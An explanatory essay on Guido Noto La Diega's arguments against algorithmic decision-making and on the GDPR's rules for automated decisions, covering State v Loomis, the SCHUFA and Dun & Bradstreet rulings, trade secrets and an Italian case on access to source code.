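# Guido Noto La Diega on the transparency and accountability of algorithmic systems

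## Why does Noto La Diega think algorithms should not replace human decision-makers?

Guido Noto La Diega (they/he) holds a chair in law, technology and innovation at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. They work on European, Italian and British law on connected devices, artificial intelligence, cloud computing, robotics and blockchain. According to their staff profile, *Professor Guido Noto La Diega*, they took a doctorate in private law at Palermo, held posts at Northumbria and Stirling, and wrote the open-access book *Internet of Things and the Law*. They have two main texts on automated decisions. In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (2018), they give ten reasons why algorithms cannot and should not replace human decision-makers, then look for legal remedies. A 2024 article with Leonardo Bezerra deals with liability for harm from AI.

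An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that software produces, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer hires them or they may cross a border. The software need not learn from data; a fixed scoring formula or a program that manages a rota also counts. *Against Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a working paper by Noto La Diega (2018), describes an Ikea worker in Milan who swapped shifts, with her employer's agreement, to look after her children. The workload system did not record the swaps and showed her working fewer than seven days a month, and Ikea dismissed her. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts only "solely automated" decisions, the legal term for those in which no human has real influence on the outcome. The paper's ten arguments also cover other algorithmic decisions, though they take the judge as the model of a decision-maker.

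### What happened in Loomis

The 2018 article opens with *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case. In Noto La Diega's account, a young man received six years in prison "for merely attempting to flee a traffic officer" and driving a car without its owner's consent. Noto La Diega writes that the sentence was so harsh because COMPAS, a commercial program for assessing the risk of reoffending, had found the man a threat to the community, and that he could not challenge its report because the program was proprietary. The working paper also says that the judge based the sentence on that report.

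The judgment supports only part of this, because "merely" leaves out the shooting. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the Wisconsin Supreme Court's majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five counts, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a short-barrelled shotgun or rifle. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less severe counts. Under the plea agreement, the prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could weigh them at sentencing. The judge told Loomis that the shooting charges would be a serious aggravating factor, and sentenced him to six years' confinement followed by five of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

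COMPAS compares a defendant's criminal file and interview answers with data on a reference group, and gives three scores from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The trial judge mentioned these scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision. At a later hearing the judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the report, and Bradley concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". The judge's statement may be discounted because the sentence was already under challenge, but Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not be challenging the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

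The Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score only when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, considering whether an offender can live safely under supervision, or setting the terms of that supervision. The score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and every report containing a score must carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy of the method.

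The Loomis case supports Noto La Diega's argument much better on secrecy. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Bradley thought it was enough that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined that opinion, added that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. COMPAS did not replace a judge, but a Wisconsin court accepted its score even though neither the court nor Loomis could examine how it was calculated.

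### Can software do a judge's work?

Two of the ten arguments hold that replacing human decision-makers is unfeasible. One is that applying the law requires interpretation. A program could match facts to a rule whose meaning was plain, but Noto La Diega agrees with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that legal rules are indeterminate enough to leave judges real discretion, and rejects Ronald Dworkin's view that every legal question has one right answer. Noto La Diega also opposes handing over the easy cases, because nobody can tell in advance which cases are easy.

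Their example is Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. Parliament rejected amendments that would have exempted "poppers", a recreational drug, and some police forces seized them once the ban took effect. Yet the ban did not cover poppers, because they act on the nervous system only indirectly, as an official advisory council had already explained. The example shows that the law can develop in ways few people expect, but it does little to show that a program could not have reached the same result, which depended on a technical point of pharmacology. Relying on Hart is also difficult, because if a legal question has several defensible answers, a program that picks one of them has not made a mistake. The remaining question is who may choose among those answers, which has little to do with whether a program is able to.

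The other feasibility argument comes from *Mind over Machine*, a 1980s book by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. They described five stages from novice to expert and argued that experts grasp a situation as a whole, while computers calculate from rules. Noto La Diega adds that judges learn from living in the world, in ways nobody can code. However, the Dreyfuses were writing about programs that follow rules. Large language models learn statistical patterns from huge quantities of text, so the Dreyfuses' argument does not extend to them without further argument.

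Noto La Diega does confront the best contrary evidence of the time. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues built a model that predicted the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights from text alone, with 79% accuracy. Noto La Diega makes four replies:

- A wrong decision in 21% of human rights cases would be unacceptable.
- The errors may themselves come from the fact that interpretation is more than text analysis.
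- Aletras and colleagues offered the model as an assisting tool, not as a substitute for a judge.
- The model worked from published judgments and not from the applicants' filings, so a human judge had already selected and interpreted the material.

The last of these is the most damaging, because a judge who has made up their mind writes up the facts to fit that decision. The first is weaker than it looks. The model was predicting the court's own rulings, so the 21% is how often it disagreed with the court, and nobody knows how often a second panel of human judges would disagree with the original one.

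Noto La Diega concedes that the claims about feasibility "may prove to be wrong soon", especially in fields with repetitive issues and plenty of precedent. Researchers have since tested language models on legal tasks, with mixed results in 2025. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% on factual correctness and under 40% on legal reasoning. One examiner commented that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

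Later findings are less favourable to the thesis. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes experiments that Eric Posner, a law professor there, presented in an April 2026 lecture. In one, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and occasionally got facts or law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests model judgments for two opposite faults, rigid application of rules and discretion without legal grounding. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided both in about 91% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 84%. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B avoided both in only 34%, and its errors were mostly ungrounded discretion. The claim that algorithms "cannot" replace human decision-makers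 is becoming harder to defend on grounds of competence, at least for the better models on test cases.

### Bias and the three black boxes

In the other eight arguments, Noto La Diega supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines can interpret and learn as people do, and asks whether anyone should want them to replace human decision-makers.

The first of two reasons for distrusting algorithms is bias. Training data and designers can both introduce prejudice into software, and a single fault is then repeated across thousands of cases. Bias also arises when people use a system for a purpose it wasn't built for. Judges use COMPAS in sentencing, for example, but Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments with placement and treatment. Bradley cites an analysis of 10,000 Florida defendants by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that black defendants were far more likely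 than white ones to be wrongly rated high-risk. Northpointe disputes the analysis.

Language models have the same problem. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study, led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which three models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding guilt, but they showed the same psychological biases. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with human participants on 25 judgments of what counts as reasonable conduct. The models' answers broadly matched those of the participants but tended to favour governments and corporations. This would matter a good deal to someone contesting a decision by a ministry or a bank.

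All this refutes the claim that algorithms are neutral, but it does not show that they are worse than judges, who are also biased. Noto La Diega bases that further claim on opacity, arguing that software inherits its trainers' prejudices and is harder than a person to inspect or hold to account.

Noto La Diega attributes the opacity to three sources, which they call the three black boxes. The organisational one is the body using the system, often a for-profit company that is required to disclose little. The technical one is the method itself, and their example is a neural network that predicts breast cancer from old mammograms without any indication of which risk factors it has found. The legal one is intellectual property, especially trade secrets, which an owner can use to refuse access to a system that experts could otherwise understand.

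Noto La Diega also claims that the more accurate an algorithm is, the less transparent it is. His support for this trade-off is thin. It comes from an engineering study of software that predicts power grid failures, and the researchers preferred the transparent option because it was easier to audit, even though it was less accurate. The case for interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to result, is that many decisions don't require this sacrifice. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model with four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed just as well as COMPAS. One study of one task cannot settle the question, and there may be no short list of variables for mammograms or free text. Still, the trade-off looks doubtful for scores built from criminal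 records, and Noto La Diega's argument would be stronger without it, because it gives vendors their best excuse for secrecy.

Language models complicate the problem of the technical black box because they produce fluent reasons for their decisions. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner objects that those reasons may not be what produced the decision. He says something similar of human judges, whose published reasoning is an "official story" that can differ from how they actually decided. The contrast between human and machine is therefore less sharp than the 2018 article suggests.

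### Reasons to trust people

The remaining six arguments concern human virtues, and they are uneven.

Conformity is the weakest of Noto La Diega's reasons. People copy the majority, which should make their behaviour consistent and predictable. But Solomon Asch, the psychologist he cites, was studying how group pressure distorts judgment. Machines also now do well on consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

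Noto La Diega also argues that people obey the law because they fear sanctions, whereas nobody can jail a program or seize its assets. A court can still fine the company that runs the program, so this point bears more on liability than on who should decide. Another of his reasons is what the political theorist Jon Elster calls the civilising force of hypocrisy. Elster's idea is that people speaking before an audience have to replace the language of self-interest with the language of reason, and that this improves them. A program can also produce the language of reason, but it has no self-interest for the audience to restrain, and it is debatable whether that is a defect.

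The argument from pluralism is much stronger. Suppose someone found the best judge in the world and replaced every court with copies. Noto La Diega asks how anyone would identify that judge, and what would then happen to minority viewpoints. These questions now have practical importance because AI models can differ sharply on legal matters. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five leading models on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9% of cases. The models were advising a party, not deciding a lawsuit, but a court system that adopted a single model would still impose that model's approach to contracts on everybody, and the choice of model might fall to procurement staff.

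Drawing on the legal scholar Thomas Colby, Noto La Diega treats empathy, the capacity to see and feel a situation from each side, as a condition of neutrality rather than the bias it is commonly thought to be. They also see it as the way justice tempers a mechanical reading of the law. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran come close to testing this view directly. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and no rewording of the instructions made the model behave more like them.

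Posner and Saran count this in the judges' favour. They write, in a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), that human judges can depart from rules that "would produce bad outcomes". The same data can also be read less favourably, because the law on war crimes takes no account of a defendant's charm, and a victim might think less of a court that was more lenient because of it. The experiment confirms that one model lacked something judges have, but it does not show whether that something is justice.

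Noto La Diega's last argument contrasts democracy with technocracy. Elected politicians debate laws in public and answer for them, and judges are either elected or legally trained. A small community of programmers writes software, and many of them work for a few companies that answer to no outside body. Parliament could vote to let a machine decide some class of cases, which would meet part of the objection, but the companies would still answer to no outside body. The sound part of his argument about interpretation also belongs here, because where the law leaves a choice open, someone the public can hold to account ought to make it. Posner is more optimistic about the technology but reaches a similar conclusion. He said of the close case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so ..."

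### Use without deference

Noto La Diega calls the article "a humanist manifesto" but concludes that judges should use algorithms to improve the quality and consistency of their decisions, as long as they do not let algorithms decide for them.

That is close to the rule in *Loomis*. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in her concurrence that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Noto La Diega and the Wisconsin court disagree about whether a judge may consider a score that nobody in the courtroom can examine. Both positions also face a practical difficulty, because a rule against deference depends on knowing how much a judge deferred. In *Loomis*, the only evidence on that point was the judge's own word. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity, and Posner expects them to rely on such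 tools increasingly, without always admitting it.

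## What explanation and human involvement do they say people are owed?

In the 2018 article, Noto La Diega looks for remedies in three areas of law and concludes that only data protection law can stop an organisation from making an algorithmic decision in the first place. Article 22 of the GDPR provides this protection and covers both companies and public bodies, but only when they use personal data.

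Take a woman who applies online for a loan. A credit agency's software calculates a score from her personal data, the bank's software compares the score with a threshold, and a refusal arrives within seconds. Under Article 22(1) she has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on her or "similarly significantly affects" her. Hers is an easy case, because recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a regulation but do not bind anyone by themselves.)

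Some cases are harder because the word "similarly" is ambiguous. Noto La Diega worried that courts might require an effect that resembles a legal one, which could exclude someone who loses work because of a permanent ban from a popular social network. Noto La Diega prefers the view of the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection authorities that issued the early guidance on the GDPR. It held that the effect must be as serious as a legal one but can be of a different kind.

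### A ban, or a right to object?

Noto La Diega argues that a "right not to be subject to" a decision is a general prohibition, so the bank must not decide this way unless an exception applies. The phrase could also mean that the bank may do so until the applicant objects, but that reading is of little use to people who don't know that software refused them.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, agreed in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The judges held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. They also held that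 calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

This is close to what Noto La Diega wanted. The UK's data protection regulator had proposed the "real influence" test for solely automated decisions in 2017. Noto La Diega objected that an applicant cannot tell whether a clerk weighed the score or just passed it on. They would apply Article 22 unless a human clearly takes the final decision in substance, not only in form. In one respect the judges went further than Noto La Diega, who predicted in the 2018 article that interim steps in a process would rarely count as decisions, since a credit score is an interim step.

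*SCHUFA* also weakens an example in the Working Party's guidance of a decision outside Article 22, in which a human decides on a loan using an automated profile. The example now holds only if the human does not rely heavily on the profile. That is a matter of degree, and the lender holds the evidence. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. An applicant whose bank overrides one low score in five would have a harder argument, and she would do better under Noto La Diega's word "clearly" than under the judges' word "strongly".

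### The exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(2) lifts the ban in three situations. The first is when the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. Noto La Diega reads "necessary" strictly, so the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method is available. On that reading, our bank could not rely on the exception, because its staff can assess a loan application, though more slowly.

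The second exception is explicit consent, which Noto La Diega thinks is a poor protection. A bank can refuse to consider an application without consent, and a person who needs the money will agree. She also can't give informed consent to a process that nobody can explain to her. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the exception should be abolished. Some applicants may want an instant answer, and consent would protect applicants better if the bank had to offer a human assessment on equal terms.

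The third exception is a national or EU law that authorises the decision. The usual examples are preventing fraud and tax evasion, but Noto La Diega sees almost no limit to the purposes a legislature might choose, and suggests that a state could let an algorithm disbar a barrister for unethical conduct. The law must at least contain suitable safeguards. Even when an exception applies, Article 22(4) generally prohibits automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, although explicit consent or a substantial public interest can permit them.

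If the bank falls within the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) gives the applicant at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to state her point of view and to contest the decision. The wording leaves some doubt about whether all three also apply when a law authorises the decision. Noto La Diega argued that they do, and the Court of Justice has since confirmed it. In the 2018 article, Noto La Diega treats these rights as a right to appeal, in which a human with real oversight must hear the applicant's side and the process must give her an effective right of defence. Noto La Diega calls this "a major victory" for those who still prefer human decisions, but notes that the GDPR leaves the steps of the appeal unclear.

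In Recital 71, the sentence "Such measure should not concern a child" comes straight after the one on safeguards. Read literally, it could mean that children get no safeguards, but Noto La Diega rejects that reading as contrary to the GDPR's purpose and concludes that children should never be subject to algorithmic decisions. The Working Party advised organisations to avoid, wherever possible, relying on the exceptions to make such decisions about children, but accepted that they might have to, for instance to protect a child's welfare. The Working Party has the better argument, because Article 22 has no wording about children for the recital to clarify, so an absolute ban would be a new rule. A ban would also stop a public body from automatically awarding a child a benefit.

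### Is there a right to an explanation?

Recital 71 lists the same safeguards as Article 22(3) but adds an explanation, which is not among the article's three rights. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these provisions together create a right to an explanation.

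Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR creates a right to be informed but not a right to an explanation. Noto La Diega reports that they saw the placement of the right to an explanation in a recital as a deliberate choice by the EU institutions during negotiations. If so, a court that read that right into Article 22 would undo a political compromise. Wachter and colleagues still wanted more accountability, and proposed a regulator that could investigate automated decisions on behalf of people who suspect discrimination. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé answered that a broad reading of Articles 15 and 22 gives people a right to "legibility", and proposed a stress test that organisations could use to check whether their systems meet it.

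Noto La Diega sides with the second camp. They concede that Article 22, read literally, contains no right to an explanation. But they argue that EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose, that recitals are evidence of that purpose, and that the GDPR exists to strengthen people's protection. They add that the duty to give information about a decision's significance and consequences can be read as a duty to explain. The argument's method is good, but its treatment of history is weaker, because a deliberate omission is also evidence of what legislators intended.

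The Court of Justice of the European Union took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced. Much like Noto La Diega, they relied on recital 71 and argued that nobody can contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. However, they placed the right in Article 15, which gives people access to information about the use of their data, and did not discuss the negotiating history. Although CK benefited from the court's answer, a Jotwell review of work on Article 22 lists the whole dispute among the "fruitless speculations" that distract lawyers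 from the protection the GDPR is meant to give.

### Must the company hand over the algorithm?

Noto La Diega argues that a company complies with the GDPR only if it gives the person both the algorithm and a non-technical account of its logic and consequences. Most people cannot read a formula, so a loan applicant would learn nothing from the algorithm alone. An expert would have nothing to test if the company provided only a plain summary.

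They base the demand on the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee. An applicant who sues will have to show what was wrong with the decision, and may need a specialist to examine the system to do so. The Working Party, however, did not think the GDPR required disclosure of the algorithm.

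The judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* accepted half of this. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement, because neither is concise or intelligible. But the judges endorsed the Working Party's guidance that the company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The loan applicant, for example, could learn that she would have passed with a longer record at her current address.

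The ruling is stricter than the 2018 article on one point. Noto La Diega accepted that some AI techniques might be impossible to explain, in which case a company should make "any reasonable effort". The judges held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain.

The facts of CK's case nevertheless support the demand for the algorithm itself. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good, although the profile behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought she also needed the scores that the same calculation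 had produced over a full year, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list, but it did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the two results differed. An explanation can be clear and still wrong, and CK could not have discovered the mismatch from the company's account alone. She was still in litigation in 2025, more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled that the company owed her an explanation. Noto La Diega's argument for expert access is strongest in cases like hers.

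### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Companies often cite trade secrets in response to such requests. Trade secrets are the main part of what Noto La Diega calls the legal black box. The GDPR gives companies some support, because access to one's data must not "adversely affect" the rights of others, and recital 63 lists trade secrets and software copyright among those rights. But the recital also says that these rights should not lead companies to withhold all information.

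In the 2018 article, Noto La Diega reads this narrowly, so that a company could not use intellectual property to refuse access. A court that ordered disclosure would protect the secret's commercial value by other means, such as forbidding the recipient to pass it on. Noto La Diega also argues that secrecy must be balanced only against the right of access, and in principle does not excuse a company from its other duties.

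Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance, so an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

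The company can no longer decide for itself that secrecy takes priority, which is a large part of what Noto La Diega wanted. But Noto La Diega would let the applicant's own expert examine the algorithm under a duty of confidence, whereas the judges guarantee only that an official will see it. An authority with few technical staff may miss what a motivated expert would find. Because the judges placed the right to an explanation in Article 15, it is also now part of the right of access, the only area where Noto La Diega accepted that secrecy counts.

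### Changes to the rules in Britain and the EU

In the 2018 article, Noto La Diega also warned that the European Commission might not find Britain's data protection adequate after Brexit, because the country's Data Protection Bill did not treat Article 22 as a general prohibition. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country outside it only if the Commission finds that country's protection adequate.

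Noto La Diega had expected that the GDPR would probably cease to apply in Britain after Brexit, leaving only the domestic Act, but Parliament kept the regulation, including Article 22, as domestic law. The European Commission approved transfers of personal data to the UK in June 2021.

Britain later abandoned the general prohibition when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take significant decisions by solely automated means in most cases, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter rules remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which is close to Noto La Diega's test of substance over form. A British bank therefore no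 longer needs an exception before it lets software refuse our loan applicant, though she can still appeal.

In December 2025, six months after the Act became law, the Commission renewed its approval until December 2031, so it evidently does not regard the general prohibition as essential. The warning has proved wrong so far, although the Court of Justice could still strike down the approval, as it has twice done with Commission decisions approving transfers to the United States.

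The Commission wants to loosen the EU's own rule too. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package would rewrite Article 22 as a statement of when organisations may take solely automated decisions, and would let them use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would overturn Noto La Diega's strict reading of "necessary" and help the bank in our example. The package is not yet law, and its text could still change before the institutions agree on it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

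### Do human reviewers just defer to the machine?

In 2018, Noto La Diega asked how meaningful human intervention can be when the reviewer faces a black box. The loan applicant could get everything Article 22 entitles her to, yet the bank employee reviewing her refusal might see the score, have forty other files to get through, and confirm the result.

Later experiments give good reason to worry. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. When participants had no AI advice, or advice without racial preferences, they chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

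Noto La Diega could reply with a standard he adopts from the Working Party's guidance. It requires a reviewer to have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and to consider all the relevant data, including anything new that the person provides. If an applicant tells the reviewer that the agency has confused her with someone else, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the score, based on information the software lacked. That may well make deference less likely, but Wilson's experiment did not test this, because its participants were not handling complaints.

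Competence alone is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with AI suggestions, which they were free to disregard and some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group classified 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

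The guidance gives a stronger answer. If staff routinely apply automated results without any actual influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated, and the organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A bank whose reviewers almost never depart from the score is therefore subject to the prohibition again and needs one of the exceptions. This works well when the nominal human is involved in the initial decision, but it does much less for an applicant who already relies on an exception's safeguards, because the remedy she is offered is review by that same kind of deferential reviewer. She would need to know how often the bank's reviewers change a decision, and neither Article 22 nor the ruling in CK's case expressly entitles her to that figure.

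## When should secret algorithms be opened to the people they affect?

Data protection law does not guarantee that people can examine the algorithm itself, so Noto La Diega looks at two other legal ways to gain access. People can use exceptions to intellectual property rights against private companies, and freedom of information law against public bodies.

### How the law closes an algorithm

Three kinds of right can protect the same scoring software. An algorithm is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value for that reason, and its owner takes steps to keep it secret. Copyright covers the program's source code and the version that machines read, but not the ideas behind it or the functions it performs. A patent can cover the underlying idea if the invention serves a technical purpose, although European patent law excludes computer programs "as such". Noto La Diega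 blames the overlap between these rights, and companies' abuse of it, for the legal black box.

To show the trend, they searched the US patent database in September 2017 and found 481,608 patents that mentioned algorithms, more than 67% of them from the previous ten years. These figures are old, and they were a loose measure even then, because the search counted any patent with the word "algorithm" anywhere in its text. They also reveal little about secrecy. An inventor must publish an invention to patent it, so a patent restricts the use of an algorithm more than knowledge of it. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, a note in the California Law Review, gives a simpler account of EU law, in which copyright and patents hardly protect algorithms and companies rely mainly on trade secrets. Anyone trying to open an algorithm should therefore probably start with trade secrets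 too.

### The right to study a program

The EU's 2009 Software Directive gives lawful users of a program the right to "observe, study or test" how it functions, in order to work out the ideas behind it. A contract term that removes this right is void. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also lets people discover a secret by studying a product they lawfully hold, but only if they have no "legally valid duty" to refrain. A company might try to create such a duty by contract.

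Noto La Diega argues that the Software Directive prevails because it is the more specific law on computer programs. The conclusion is sound, and it follows more directly from the fact that a void term cannot create a legal duty.

Noto La Diega gives the example of someone who buys an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon's terms forbid users to "reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" the Alexa service. Noto La Diega concludes that this clause would be enforceable under the Trade Secrets Directive alone, but that the Software Directive makes it unenforceable.

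The example has two problems. The quoted agreement seems to be for developers rather than people who buy the speaker, since a footnote mentions an update for developers in India. More seriously, decompiling a program means reconstructing its code, which goes further than observing how it behaves. British law has a separate exception that allows decompiling to make programs work together. An Echo owner can therefore give the speaker a thousand commands and record the responses, whatever the contract says, but the right to study does not clearly let her decompile its software.

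If trade secrets did prevail, a person who disclosed an algorithm might still have a public-interest defence. Under the directive, they must have revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. Britain has a broader defence that does not depend on wrongdoing, though the person must still prove that disclosure serves the public and doesn't merely satisfy its curiosity. Noto La Diega suggests that a company's use of secrecy to get around the Software Directive might itself count as wrongdoing. Even if a court accepted that, the defence would mostly help insiders, because someone like a rejected loan applicant has no secret to disclose.

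Noto La Diega calls intellectual property "more a problem, than a solution" and gives four reasons why this route is weak:

- Overlapping rights make the legal black box very hard to open.
- The right to study a program belongs to its lawful users, and people affected by algorithmic decisions rarely use the software that makes them.
- No court had used these exceptions to open an algorithmic black box.
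- The work takes considerable skill, and it is unclear whether an outside expert hired by a lawful user would also count as one.

The second reason alone would defeat most claims. Banks run their scoring software on their own computers, so customers never have a copy to study.

### Did Noto La Diega's view change?

Noto La Diega returned to Alexa in *The Internet of Things at the Intersection of Data Protection and Trade Secrets* (2020), written with the business law scholar Cristiana Sappa. In March 2019 the two had sent Amazon a request for personal data. Amazon replied with a spreadsheet of times, device codes, countries and software versions, but gave no explanation and left out the profile it builds of each user. It did not comply when they asked for more. Noto La Diega and Sappa suspect that trade secrets were the reason. They propose that consumers combine the exceptions in trade secrets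 law with their GDPR rights, such as access and data portability. The 2018 article had also called for an integrated approach, but its practical advice was to rely on intellectual property only when no personal data was involved.

Noto La Diega's later book, *The Internet of Things (You Don't Own) under Bourgeois Law* (2023), is harsher about intellectual property. It draws on Marx to describe intellectual property as a way for companies to keep collecting rent from objects that people think they have bought. The chapter also gives much more attention to digital locks, the technical measures that stop people from copying or altering software. Breaking a lock can be unlawful even when nobody has infringed copyright, so a right to study a program may be of little use if the manufacturer has locked it. Noto La Diega doubts that many users will go to court over this and suggests, as a radical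 option, abolishing software patents and relying on copyright alone.

Their reading of the law has changed little. In the chapter, they still hold that data protection can prevail over intellectual property, with limited exceptions for the rights of access and portability. But they put less hope in individuals opening devices for themselves and more in changing the law.

### The Italian teachers' case

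Algorithms used by public bodies are easier to get access to, at least in Italy. In 2016 the education ministry used a program to transfer teachers between provinces, and the teachers' union Gilda-Unams asked to see the algorithm so that it could defend its members. In TAR Lazio (2017), the regional administrative court in Rome ordered the release of the source code. Noto La Diega describes this as the first known case in which a court used freedom of information to do so, although a French commission on access to public documents had backed the release of income tax software in 2015.

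The ministry refused the union twice. On 15 September 2016 it handed over a memorandum from HPE Services, the company that had written the program, instead of the algorithm. The first five pages summarised the rules on transfers. The rest described how the program prepared the data, assigned areas and schools, and published the results, with a few examples. The union's lawyer objected that this description omitted some conditions in the collective agreement, and asked for the source code.

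In October the ministry refused that as well, arguing that copyright protects software and that source code is not an "administrative document". Italy's Administrative Procedure Act of 1990 gives people with a direct, specific and current interest access only to administrative documents.

The court decided the second point by looking at what the program did. Unlike a word processor, which an official uses to type up a decision, the program had chosen the teachers' new posts by itself, and the whole procedure had taken place inside it. The Act's definition also covers material of private origin that a public body holds and uses for public purposes, so it didn't matter that a contractor had written the code. The ministry was free to adopt a new tool, but teachers could not lose access as a result. The judges answered the objection that few people can read source code by saying that those affected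 can hire an expert.

They accepted that the memorandum let an ordinary citizen understand how the program worked. But it was one side's account of its own software, and only the source code would show whether the program contained errors. This reasoning is very close to Noto La Diega's view that people need both a plain explanation and the algorithm itself.

The judges assumed that copyright protected the program, but copyright is not among the Act's grounds for refusing access. The union would also not harm the owner's economic interests, which copyright protects, by reading the code. The ministry had cited a newer law that any citizen can use and that does allow refusals to protect intellectual property. The court replied that the newer law exists for general scrutiny of government, while the 1990 Act helps people defend their own interests and can therefore give deeper access. It gave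 the ministry 30 days to release the code, which the union could use only to protect its members.

Noto La Diega supports the result but thinks the reasoning on copyright resembles American "fair use", a flexible doctrine that European law lacks. In their view, Italian copyright reserves only the economic use of a work, so the union would not infringe it. They add that trade secrets and patents may not block access under the 1990 Act either, since it contains no exception for intellectual property. This goes further than the ruling, because the ministry had relied only on copyright and HPE had claimed no rights in the program in its memorandum.

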